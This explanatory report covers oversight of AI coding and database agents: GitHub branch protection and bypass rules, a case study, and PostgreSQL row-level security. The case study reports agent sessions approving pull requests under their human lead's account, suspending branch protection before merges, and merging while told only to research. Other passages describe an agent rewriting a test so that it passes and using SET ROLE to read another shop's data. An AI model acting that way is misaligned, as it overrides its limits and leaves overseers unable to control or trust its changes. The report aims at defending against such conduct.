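GitHub also restricts workflows, the automatic jobs that test or publish code. A workflow may hold secrets, such as the key to the shop's ledger. By default, workflows don't run on the agent's changes until someone with write permission approves the run. GitHub advises that person to check changes to workflow files especially closely, because they can alter what a job does with its secrets.

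GitHub stores the secrets for the agent's sessions separately from workflow secrets. According to GitHub, the agent cannot read the workflow secrets during a session. But once a workflow runs the agent's code, that code may be able to use them. Approving a workflow run can therefore temporarily expand the agent's effective authority.

GitLab, another code host, also has protected branches and calls pull requests merge requests. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) sets requirements for both hosts in its *Branch protection rules*. UKHSA projects on GitLab must require merge requests for all changes and let only users with the Maintainer role, which gives broad control over a project, merge them. If the shop adopted these rules, an agent with a lower role could propose a fix but not merge it. An agent with the Maintainer role would need another restriction.

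### Exceptions to the rules for agents

GitHub initially disabled its agent in any project with a ruleset containing a requirement that the agent couldn't meet. In November 2025, GitHub announced in *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* that administrators can add the agent to a ruleset's bypass list, which names the people, teams and apps that don't have to follow its rules. The requirements still apply to human developers.

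GitHub's example was a rule requiring signed commits, which carry cryptographic evidence of who made them. The agent couldn't sign its commits at the time, but it has been able to since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Administrators who put the agent on a bypass list only for this reason can now take it off. GitHub notes that the agent may still be unable to follow some other rules about commit metadata, such as the author's email address or the message format.

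A bypass applies to a whole ruleset. If the shop puts its rules on commit messages and required review in the same ruleset, exempting the agent from the message rule also exempts it from the review rule. Even then, GitHub would still bar its own agent from merging pull requests, but another app on the bypass list might have no such restriction. The shop should put the message rule in a separate ruleset and leave the agent subject to the review rule.

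Bypasses also differ in what they allow and record. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* describes an option that limits a bypass to pull requests, so the actor can't push directly and leaves a clear record of its changes. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduces an exemption that skips enforcement silently, whereas an ordinary bypass requires an explicit action and leaves a prominent entry in the audit log. GitHub intends the exemption for trusted programs that make many changes, such as migration tools. It is a poor choice for an agent that reads customers' messages, because the shop might not notice when the agent stops following the usual rules.

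In March 2026, GitHub added another exception, described in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. Administrators can let workflows run on the agent's changes without a person's approval, though approval is still required by default. Skipping it lets the agent find out sooner whether its tests pass, but GitHub warns that the setting may let unreviewed code gain write access to the project or reach workflow secrets. The faster feedback may be worth that risk for a workflow that only runs tests and holds no valuable keys, but it almost certainly isn't for one that holds the ledger's key.

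### Where branch protection stops

The largest exception is for administrators, who are exempt from a branch protection rule's restrictions by default, although GitHub has a setting to include them. Even then, an administrator can edit the rule, so the protection fails the first test of independence if the agent can access an administrator's token. Rulesets have the same weakness, and an administrator can disable one without deleting it.

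Protection covers only the branches that administrators choose. They can choose by name pattern, so one rule can cover every branch whose name contains "release". If the shop protects main but publishes urgent fixes from a branch named hotfix, a change can reach customers without passing main's checks, so the shop has to protect every branch from which it publishes code. GitHub's free plan offers protected branches only for public projects, so the shop needs a paid plan if its project is private.

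Workflows can cause harm before anyone merges a change. Required review on main would not have stopped the test that posted a real refund with the build job's key, because that test ran on the agent's own branch. Some rules even require running unmerged code. For example, GitHub can require a successful deployment to a test environment before a merge, and that environment may have its own keys. A workflow might also approve a pull request, so GitHub added a setting to forbid this.

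A public project can also leak data before a merge. If the agent pushes customers' addresses to its own branch as test data, anyone can read them there, and rejecting the pull request later doesn't undo the leak.

Push rulesets come closer to solving this problem. They apply to every branch and can reject commits by file path, type or size, but GitHub offers them only for private and internal projects. A private project could reject all spreadsheet files, for example, though the agent could still put the addresses in a code file. A push ruleset could also keep the agent from changing workflow files, if the agent isn't on its bypass list.

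### One fix under two configurations

Suppose a developer named Omar asks GitHub's agent to fix the double-click bug. The shop could have either of two configurations. The sound one resembles UKHSA's requirements for GitHub, which include a pull request, at least one approval, fresh approval after new commits, up-to-date checks and no bypassing the pull request. It adds a code owner and stricter control of workflows.

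| Setting | Sound configuration | Weak configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Required approval | One from the payments team | One from anyone with write permission, other than Omar |
| Commit after approval | Needs a new approval | Keeps the old approval |
| Test result | Must come from the test service and use the latest main | Can come from any source and use an older main |
| Workflows | Wait for a person; tests use a practice ledger | Run immediately; tests hold the real ledger's key and a write token |

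With the sound configuration, the agent pushes its 12 lines to a new branch, along with a test that submits the same refund twice. No workflow runs yet. Omar sees that the test posts refunds, confirms that it will use the practice ledger, and starts the workflow. The test passes. Omar's own approval doesn't count, so he asks Ruth to review the fix, and she approves it.

The merge conflict then appears, and the agent pushes the commit that raises the limit to £500. GitHub dismisses Ruth's approval, and the workflows wait again. Ruth notices the new limit and requests changes. The agent restores the £50 limit, Omar starts the tests again, and they pass against the latest version of main. Ruth approves this version and Omar merges it.

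This process takes time, because Ruth has reviewed the fix three times and Omar has started the tests at least twice. It also depends on Ruth noticing one changed number. If she looked only at the conflicting lines, she might approve the £500 limit, and GitHub would accept her approval. How carefully people review agents' code is a separate empirical question.

With the weak configuration, the tests run as soon as the agent pushes its first commit. The new test uses the real ledger's key, so it may pay a customer before anyone has looked at the code. Ruth approves the 12 lines, and her approval remains valid after the agent pushes the commit with the higher limit. If an existing test for the £50 limit fails, the agent might change the test to expect £500. A script that runs with the workflow's write token could instead set the test's status to "successful".

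Omar sees a pull request with one approval and a passing test, just as he did with the sound configuration. He merges it, and the £500 limit goes live. The shop required review and tests, but Ruth reviewed an earlier revision, and the test result no longer shows that the old limit works.

### After the merge

Branch protection controls which code enters a branch, not what the program does after the shop deploys it. Suppose the refund page reads its limit from a database table instead of the code. An agent that can write to that table can raise the limit without making a commit, so GitHub has nothing to check. The approved code may also have a flaw that appears only when a customer enters an unusual amount. In both cases, the ledger needs its own limit to block an excessive refund.

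If a bad change reaches main, the shop can revert it with another pull request. GitHub notes that a linear history, with no merge commits, can make this easier. But reverting the £500 limit changes only the code, so the ledger will still show every refund the page posted while the higher limit was live.

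## What an approval shows when agents write, review and merge

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task between at least two people so that nobody can complete it alone. In the shop's accounts office, for example, one employee might enter a supplier's invoice and another release the payment. Required review applies the same idea to code, so Omar writes a change and Ruth approves it.

GitHub's record of that approval contains an account, a revision, a decision and a time. To treat it as evidence that Ruth checked Omar's work, the shop has to rely on three premises:

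1. Two accounts mean two people.
2. The second person examined the change.
3. That person could have refused it.

When all of them hold, a harmful change can reach main only if two people both make a mistake or conspire. The protection is weaker if any of them fails, but GitHub's record may look the same.

Omar could have approved his own work by borrowing Ruth's password, but he would have known he was cheating. An agent that works through a developer's login can approve its own work under the developer's name as part of its normal routine.

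### Agents behind a person's account

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, documents such a routine at Bashi AI, a London startup where he is the technical lead. The company's software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Its prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of a company's controls. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve changes. Bashi AI chose to offer approval by someone other than the author as its evidence, although SOC 2 doesn't prescribe review by two people.

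The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. No agent had its own GitHub account, and the sessions mostly worked through Manji's, which could also change the branch protection rules.

The study covers all 786 pull requests the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records of reviews, commits and test runs with the transcripts of his agent sessions, which include each agent's commands. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones begin on 14 September. He also used the team's written briefs and change log, and asked the two engineers five questions about their reviewing.

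Manji linked 229 of the pull requests to agents through explicit markers, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. He inferred a link for another 428 because they came from his account, where agent sessions opened nearly all pull requests. The transcripts supported this inference in 330 of the 342 cases he could check. In total, he linked 657 pull requests, or 84%, to agents.

Bashi AI's rule required an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass in one named test. It applied to main and to the production branch, from which the company releases its software. Manji did not assume that GitHub had enforced this rule every time. He recomputed from the records whether each merge had what he calls the core gate property. For a pull request whose final revision was *h* and whose merge happened at time *t*, the property holds if:

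- an account other than the author's approved *h* before *t*, this was that account's latest review before the merge, and nobody had dismissed it; and
- the latest run of the required test on *h* to start before *t* also finished before *t* and succeeded.

Manji retrieved every attempt at the test, so a rerun couldn't hide an earlier failure. The results below leave out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates the software libraries the product uses.

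| Period and destination | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Test passed before the merge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

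During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none. From 3 October, enforcement stayed on, and all 263 merges into main had the required approval. An auditor who looked only at GitHub's records would find nothing wrong with them.

For 71 of them (27%), however, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of these cases, the change also showed signs that a different agent, working for one of the engineers, had helped to write it, but GitHub's record showed two developers. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

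Between 28 September and 16 October, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests from his colleagues, and agent sessions submitted every approval. As he had intended, a session reviewed the code, checked that the tests had passed and then approved the pull request. About two-thirds of the approval commands ran a script that approved a pull request only if every check had passed on its latest revision.

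Manji made some of those decisions himself and had a session submit the approval, and he left others entirely to the sessions. Nobody recorded which were which, so he cannot say how many were his own. All 71 merges satisfied the approval rule, but because nobody can now establish who decided each one, they don't prove that 71 human decisions were missing.

The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from their computers, so he could not check whether agents had submitted some of those approvals too.

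The study covers one company with three developers, and full enforcement was in place for only two weeks. Manji also studied his own account. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers he surveyed. Claude helped with the analysis and writing, and no auditor has assessed the evidence.

The central count still seems fairly solid. It comes from matching logged commands to GitHub events, and Manji checked 15 of the approval matches by hand and found them all correct. It is also an awkward result for a company to publish before an audit. But a single case can't show how often other teams let agents approve through people's accounts.

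### Evidence that someone examined the change

If Ruth doesn't share her account, her approval comes from a second person, but it doesn't show how much of the change she read. Manji asked the two engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered 3 and the other 4.

The engineer who answered 3 uses review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings, decides whether to block the change and posts the final text. A person makes the decision but may never see a flaw that the agents missed.

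Both engineers said review helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One test that had passed on the shared test system failed in three of five runs on one engineer's computer. The same engineer said reapproving a change after a routine branch update took almost no effort and added little. GitHub records the same kind of approval in both situations.

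Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, analysed 25,264 pull requests that GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code produced in 2,361 public projects between May and July 2025. One person handled 88.7% of the pull requests. In 78.9%, that person both reviewed the agent's work and added commits, and in 9.8% they only reviewed it. Two or more people took part in the remaining 11.3%. Larger projects involved several people more often, but even there most often only one person took part.

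These shares are slightly uncertain. The paper gives 19,488 pull requests for the most common pattern, which is 77.1% of 25,264. The paper leaves some rare patterns out of its analysis, which may explain part of the difference. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion that one person usually handled the work.

That person had probably often asked the agent for the change too. If so, the same developer requested, reviewed and merged the work, which GitHub's rule against counting the requester's approval is meant to prevent. But many of these projects may never have required a second reviewer, and a small volunteer project may not have anyone else to review changes. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, note that the public dataset lacks branch protection settings because GitHub reveals them only to accounts with administrative access. Raida and Hou's figures therefore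 describe how people worked with agents in 2025, but they can't show how many projects had a two-person rule that failed.

Even "reviewed" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same collection and distinguished comments that steer an agent from other human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that the study found many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that people often supervised the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Raida and Hou, by contrast, sorted pull requests into patterns that all include a reviewer. They also counted anyone who merged or closed a pull request as a participant, so the studies may differ partly in what they treat as involvement.

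*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) distinguishes between whether any person reviewed a merged change and whether anyone other than its author did. If Omar is the only person who comments on his pull request, it has human activity but no second reviewer.

Not all review of agents' code is careless, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect closer attention or code that needed more correction.

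### Merge rates and review quality

A second reviewer had little apparent effect on how often projects merged agents' work. According to Raida in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These figures don't show that one reviewer is as good as two.

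Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests contain a serious flaw. A careful reviewer rejects those 20 and merges the rest. A careless reviewer rejects 20 at random, which on average stops four flawed changes and lets 16 through. Both reviewers have a merge rate of 80%. A third reviewer might repair the 20 flawed changes and merge all 100, for a merge rate of 100%.

Comparing the quality of review would require data on what happened after the merge, such as how often developers reverted or had to fix a change, which Raida and Hou's data don't include. The two groups also did different work, with new features the most common task when one person handled the pull request and fixes the most common when several did. If fixes are easier or harder to get right than features, a comparison of later faults would also have to account for that.

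### The power to refuse

Ruth's approval also shows little if the change would have gone ahead without it. At Bashi AI, 24 merges between 28 September and 16 October lacked the core gate property. Manji traced them to suspended enforcement, a script that misread test results, and branches the rule didn't cover.

Most of the violations happened because enforcement had been suspended. Agent sessions using Manji's account switched off part of the protection before individual merges and restored it afterwards, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. In this period, 17 merges into main or production broke the company's rule. Thirteen received approval later, when it was too late to refuse the change, and four never received it.

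Every change to the protection settings in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts would not show changes made through GitHub's website. The rule failed the first two tests of independence because the agents' credentials could both change it and supply an approval it required. Manji found no further suspension of the approval or test requirement after 3 October. But the agents could still suspend either requirement, so the clean record on main depended partly on their not doing so.

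On 1 October, while GitHub's enforcement was off, the script relied on a summary of the test results instead of the required test. It merged four pull requests that lacked a pass and recorded them as passing. Manji's team corrected the script. GitHub's enforcement would have provided a second check, independent of the script.

The uncovered branches mattered because agents often split a large change into a chain of pull requests, each based on the previous one's branch. On 14 October a session merged seven of these into one another in 58 seconds. For six, the approval applied to an older revision and the tests on the new one hadn't started. These merges broke no company rule because none went directly into main or production. GitHub then required a new approval and a passing test before the combined change could enter main.

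All six delayed tests eventually passed, and combining small changes before a final review can be sensible. But it meant that an engineer who had approved eight separate pull requests now had to approve 1,325 changed lines across 56 files in one decision. GitHub's record can't show whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as the individual pull requests.

An approval can also hide a reviewer's refusal to accept a change as it stands. Just after the study period, one engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone made a particular correction first. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the correction. The engineer should have requested changes instead, because GitHub enforces the reviewer's decision but not conditions written in the accompanying text.

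### Restoring the link between approvals and people

Bashi AI's experience gives little support for relying on instructions alone to restrict agents. In August, a session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of the 45 standing corrections that the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as instructions, 7 had partial technical enforcement and 3 had full enforcement.

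Manji's main proposal is to give agents their own identities and keep the credentials for approving changes with people. This alone wouldn't be enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open a pull request also lets it submit a review. The approval rule therefore has to exclude agents, which a team can do by requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as owners. Agents can still comment and submit reviews, but their approvals won't meet the requirement. Agents also must not have access to the owners' credentials, and Manji would let only people change protection settings.

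He also recommends recording who made each decision. An agent could write "Ruth agreed to this" in a comment, so the record is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. An approval from Ruth's own protected account would qualify. The team should also say what an approval means, since at Bashi AI it didn't always mean that someone had read every line.

Several other proposals deal with evidence that is missing or out of date:

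- Someone other than the person who made the latest push should approve it.
- If merges between working branches need evidence, the rules should cover those branches too.
- Merge scripts should read the required test on the exact revision.
- The team should recompute the core gate property on a schedule and log every change to the protection settings, with the reason.

Recomputing the property would catch a merge made while enforcement was off, but not the 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals, because all of them passed. Separate identities and a record of decisions therefore matter more for the problem Manji found.

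Most of these remedies are untested at Bashi AI. The team corrected its merge script during the study, but three days after the study ended its agents were still using Manji's account. He planned to introduce separate identities before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals to the auditor.

### Approvals from AI reviewers

An agent can also approve a change under its own name. GitHub introduced this option for Copilot code review as a public preview in September 2026. Copilot now assesses in every review whether the pull request is ready to approve, but by default this is only advice. If administrators turn on approvals, Copilot can submit one that counts towards the required number.

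GitHub lets administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. A company can forbid them in all its organisations or let each organisation decide. An organisation can do the same for its projects, and a project's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The shop, for example, could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages and leave the refund page to Ruth. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, and someone can request another review.

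Without a path limit, the option could undo part of the protection around GitHub's coding agent. Suppose the shop requires one approval and Omar asks the agent for a fix. His approval doesn't count, but Copilot's review might count as the required one, and Omar could then merge the change. GitHub's announcement describes no exception for changes that its agent wrote. Copilot would be correctly logged as the approver, which is better than the situation at Bashi AI, but Omar would still be the only person involved.

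Other companies give AI reviewers different amounts of power. Manji reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that in November 2026 Anthropic launched a trial version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub.

At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the reviewer checks code against the company's written engineering standards. If a change violates a mandatory requirement in an enforced standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on severity. Other findings are only recommendations. Cloudflare says the reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations since early 2026 and withheld approval because of almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. The figures don't show how many of those findings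 were correct, or how many violations it missed.

OpenAI says on its alignment research blog that it automatically reviews every internal pull request. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026) lists a stronger claim from The New Stack, a software news site, that the AI can also block code. The listing has only a headline and a one-line description, without details of what the AI can block or whether an engineer can overrule it. An AI can review every pull request without having the power to block any, so the claim about blocking needs firmer support.

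Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that developers often waited hours for a first human review. An AI reviewer usually takes minutes, can examine every change and applies the same written standards every time. Its findings may vary somewhat between runs, but it won't skip part of a diff for lack of time. Manji cites Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review.

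The main objection is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI author. The probability that a change brings a flaw into main is

P(flaw) × P(missed | flaw),

where the second term is the probability that the reviewer misses a flaw that the author has made. Suppose an agent leaves a serious flaw in 10 of every 100 changes. If its reviewer misses 20% of those flaws, two reach main. If the reviewer misreads the task in the same way as the author and misses 70%, seven do. Testing the reviewer on flaws from other authors wouldn't reveal this problem, because it might catch those easily.

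Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explains that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are part of the same Codex model. Developers reacted positively to the reviewer more than 80% of the time, but they can only react to the comments they receive, so this figure is weak evidence about flaws that both the generator and the reviewer missed. Gong (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, found that AI reviewers can approve code that still contains vulnerabilities.

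A model from a different developer might reduce the overlap, although models with similar training could still share mistakes. Evidence from outside the change probably helps more. OpenAI found that its reviewer caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code. That fits what engineers at Bashi AI said about their most useful reviews.

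Human reviewers share blind spots too, and a tired developer who approves whatever passes the tests may well miss more than a good AI reviewer. But an AI approval can't satisfy a rule that requires two people. Manji cites a draft of SLSA, a security standard for software supply chains, that requires two trusted persons to agree to each change to a protected branch. SOC 2 is more flexible, so a company could try to justify AI approval to an auditor if it disclosed the practice.

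Letting an AI reviewer block a change is less risky for the shop than letting it give the only approval. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a fix to the refund page, Ruth loses some time but can overrule it. If it wrongly approves a change that raises the refund limit to £500, customers may receive larger refunds before anyone notices.

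## Row-level security in databases

Branch protection controls the refund page's code, but the agent also reads orders from a database, and nobody reviews each query before it runs. Suppose the shop sells through an e-commerce platform that stores all its shops' orders in one database. The shop is number 17 on the platform, and a competitor is number 42. Each shop has an agent that answers staff questions about sales. Both agents need to read the table of orders, but neither should see the other shop's data.

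### Tables, roles and grants

A relational database stores data in tables, with one row for each item and one column for each property. Programs send it statements in a language called SQL. SELECT reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. A role is the account under which the database runs a statement. A grant gives a role permission to run one kind of statement on a table or on some of its columns.

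*Row Security Policies*, a chapter in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, gives an example of grants on a table of user accounts. Ordinary users may read everyone's name and home phone number but not their scrambled passwords. If a user named Alice asks for the whole table, the database returns "permission denied", but if she lists only the permitted columns, she gets them for every user.

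Row-level security controls access to individual rows through policies, which are conditions that the database tests on each row. Grants alone can't separate one row from another, so if shop 17's role may read the amounts in the orders table, it may read shop 42's amounts too.

Only a table's owner can enable row-level security or add a policy. Once the owner enables it, ordinary reads and writes need a policy that allows them. If there is no policy, other roles see no rows and can't change any, so forgetting to write one breaks the agent's queries instead of exposing data.

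A policy can have two conditions. The USING condition decides which existing rows a role can read, change or delete. The WITH CHECK condition decides which new or changed rows the role can save. If the owner writes only a USING condition, PostgreSQL also applies it to new and changed rows. The owner can also limit a policy to some roles or to one kind of statement.

PostgreSQL checks the policy before any condition or function in the agent's query, so rewording the query doesn't get around the policy. The only functions it may run earlier are those marked as leakproof, which must not reveal anything about the data they receive.

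### Five orders from two shops

The platform's table contains five orders.

| Order | Shop | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | shop_17 | £40 |
| 102 | shop_17 | £25 |
| 103 | shop_42 | £300 |
| 104 | shop_17 | £60 |
| 105 | shop_42 | £30 |

Each shop's agent logs in under a role with the shop's name. The platform sets up the protection with three statements:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

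CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (shop = current_user)
  WITH CHECK (shop = current_user);

GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON orders TO shop_17, shop_42;
```

Here `current_user` is the role that is running the statement. A manager at shop 17 asks for total sales, and the agent sends a query that doesn't mention any shop:

```sql
SELECT sum(amount) FROM orders;
```

The database tests the condition on all five rows and finds it true for orders 101, 102 and 104, so it adds £40, £25 and £60 and returns £125. Under shop 42's role, the same query returns £330. Without the policy, both agents would get £455. The policy filters the rows by shop even if the agent omits that filter from its query, whether by mistake or because of a hidden instruction in a customer's message.

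Writes can fail in several ways. The table shows what happens when shop 17's agent tries five changes.

| Attempted change | What the database finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set order 101 to £35 | The old and new rows both belong to shop 17 | One row changes |
| Set order 103 to £0 | The old row fails the USING condition | No row changes, and there is no error |
| Move order 101 to shop 42 | The new row fails the WITH CHECK condition | Error |
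| Add a £500 order for shop 42 | The new row fails the WITH CHECK condition | Error |
| Delete order 101 | The role has no grant for DELETE | Error |

The agent can still set one of its own orders to £4,000, because the policy checks only the shop. A stricter WITH CHECK condition could also limit the amount. In PostgreSQL's example, Alice may change her login shell, but only to one of five listed shells.

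The silent result for order 103 doesn't reveal whether the order exists, but this secrecy can mislead an agent. If a platform employee asks shop 17's agent for the whole platform's sales, the agent gets £125 and no warning that two orders are missing, so it may well report £125 as the total.

PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting can guard against incomplete results where they would be dangerous, such as a backup that silently leaves out rows. When it is set to off, the policies stay in force, but a query returns an error if a policy would filter its results. The platform could use this for reports that have to cover every shop.

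### Combining several policies

A table can have several policies, and their type determines how they combine. A permissive policy opens access to some rows, while a restrictive policy adds a condition that rows must also meet. If permissive policies P₁ to Pₘ and restrictive policies R₁ to Rₙ apply to a statement, the database allows a row when

(P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₘ) and R₁ and R₂ and … and Rₙ.

*Policies (Row Level Security)*, from the documentation of another database, CedarDB, gives the same rule in words: a row must pass at least one permissive policy and every restrictive policy. A table with only restrictive policies therefore returns no rows.

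Suppose the platform reserves orders above £50 for human staff by adding a restrictive policy with the condition `amount <= 50`. Shop 17's agent can then read only orders 101 and 102, and its total falls to £65.

However, policies are permissive by default, so if the platform's developer leaves out `AS RESTRICTIVE`, the agent sees every order that belongs to shop 17 or costs at most £50. Its total rises to £155, which includes shop 42's £30 order. The policy widens the agent's access instead of narrowing it as intended, and the database reports no error because the policy is valid. The platform could catch this by logging in as each shop and comparing the results with the expected totals.

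### How the user's identity reaches the database

The policy is only as reliable as the value of `current_user`. In PostgreSQL's example, a single session starts as the administrator and switches to Alice with a one-line `SET ROLE` command. The platform's own program could likewise log in under a shared role, switch to `shop_17`, run the agent's query and return the result.

This is unsafe if the agent writes the SQL and the program passes it on unchanged. The shared role must be able to switch to any shop, so the agent can put `SET ROLE shop_42` in front of its query. The policy then correctly shows the agent shop 42's orders. An attacker could ask for this in a customer's message, or the agent might try it on its own after failing to find an order. The same problem arises if the policy reads a shop number from a setting that the agent can change.

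Logging the agent in directly as `shop_17`, with no right to switch to another role, avoids this. Alternatively, the agent could choose from a list of prepared queries and supply only values such as an order number. The program that verified the staff member's login would then set the role, and the agent could not send a command to change it.

A pool of connections creates a different risk. Opening a database connection takes time, so a program may keep several open and use each for many users in turn. Suppose the program switches a connection to `shop_17`, answers a question and returns the connection to the pool without resetting the role. If the next question comes from shop 42 and a bug skips the switch to `shop_42`, the database correctly applies its policy for shop 17, and the agent gives shop 42's manager shop 17's sales figure of £125.

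The program should therefore reset the connection after every request, including requests that fail halfway, to a role that no policy allows to read orders. If the program later fails to set a shop for a request, the agent gets no rows. This exposes no data, and somebody will probably notice the missing rows.

### Asking the model to respect permissions

The platform could instead describe each shop's permissions in the model's prompt and rely on the model to write queries that stay within them. Researchers have tested this with text-to-SQL systems, which turn ordinary-language questions into SQL queries.

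*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the public question collections Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. For each of the 53 databases behind them, a language model generated plausible job roles and specified which columns and operations each role could use. Automatic checks rejected sets of roles that were too similar, too strict or too lax. At least three of four human reviewers then had to approve each set, and 28 of the 53 passed on the first attempt.

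Pairing the 3,160 questions with these roles produced 21,502 test cases. In each case, the model's prompt includes the role's permissions. The model should write the query if the reference answer needs only permitted columns and operations, and refuse otherwise. A case counts as a violation if the model writes a query when it should have refused, or if its query uses a forbidden column or operation.

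The table shows violations as a share of all requests in a test run for 5 of the 13 models. The last row shows the share of cases in the full set that called for a refusal.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
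| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Cases that called for refusal | 47% | 65% | 76% |

Snowflake-R1-7b is a small model trained to write SQL. Its violation rate is close to the share of forbidden requests in Spider and BIRD, and it hardly ever refused a permitted request. It seems to have written a query almost every time, whatever the permissions were, so a model can evidently be good at writing SQL without following access rules.

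However, these figures overstate how much data would have leaked. In the BIRD test, GPT-5-mini averaged 194 violations in 1,534 requests, but 126 of those queries used only permitted columns. A database would have run them, and the user would usually have received an answer to a different question, which is an accuracy error rather than a leak. The model generated queries for real but forbidden columns in about 69 requests, or 4.5%.

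Harder questions brought more violations, and so did queries that joined more tables. The obvious remedies had mixed results:

- Removing forbidden columns from the description of the database more than doubled GPT-5-mini's violation rate, from 12.7% to 26.8%. It often answered with whatever columns were left instead of refusing, and it also guessed the names of hidden columns more often.
- Extra training on examples cut the violations of one small model, Llama3-SQLCoder-8b, from 50% to 6% on Spider. But it then wrongly refused 20% of requests, and its share of correct answers to permitted questions fell from 61% to 45%.
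- Adding worked examples to the prompt helped one model slightly and made another worse.

Fei and colleagues also tested row-level rules on 298 cases from five databases. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of requests and wrongly refused another 9.2%. DeepSeek V3.2's non-reasoning version broke them in 50.3%. The test is too small to rank models closely, but it suggests that strong models can follow row limits fairly well while refusing some legitimate questions.

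None of the tested models is newer than 2025, and current ones may do better. Even a better model would have to comply every time to match the policy on the orders table. The tests also contained no attacks, but an agent that reads customers' messages would face people who try to persuade it to break the rules.

### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can check the query before it runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement with a single model that decides alone and with models trained on access rules. The paper also extends two text-to-SQL benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, by giving each database four roles, which range from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. The extended sets contain about 19,600 and 35,800 cases.

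On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini caught 76% of forbidden requests when working alone without examples in its prompt, and 95% when one copy wrote the query and another checked it. But about 22% of the pair's refusals were wrong. On a scale where 1 means perfect refusals, a version of Mistral-7B trained on the Spider collection scored 0.93 on Spider but only 0.66 on BIRD.

Every arrangement performed worse with long policies. As the average policy grew from about 2,700 characters to 22,700, the reported share of requests that the pair of models wrongly permitted rose from 5.5% to 33%. Klisura and colleagues also report that the pair caught 97% of forbidden requests under the long policies, so the two figures can't both be right as labelled. The 33% would be consistent with a count of wrong refusals. Either way, the pair decided about a third of these requests wrongly, whereas a database applies a long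 list of grants as exactly as a short one.

Some smaller models wrote "Access Denied" and then produced a full or partial query anyway. A program that looks for SQL in the model's output and runs it would ignore the refusal.

Telling a model about permissions can still help users. Fei and colleagues describe a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee. The natural query needs a staff table that the analyst can't read, so the database rejects it. A model that takes the permissions into account could explain the limit or find a permitted alternative. They treat this as a complement to the database's own enforcement, which they think should stay in place.

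### Limiting which columns the model can write

A third approach restricts the model's output while the model is writing. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) presents a system called PCC-SQL. A language model writes a query one small piece at a time and scores every possible next piece. Whenever the next piece is part of a column name, PCC-SQL removes the forbidden columns from the choices. If no permitted column remains, it refuses.

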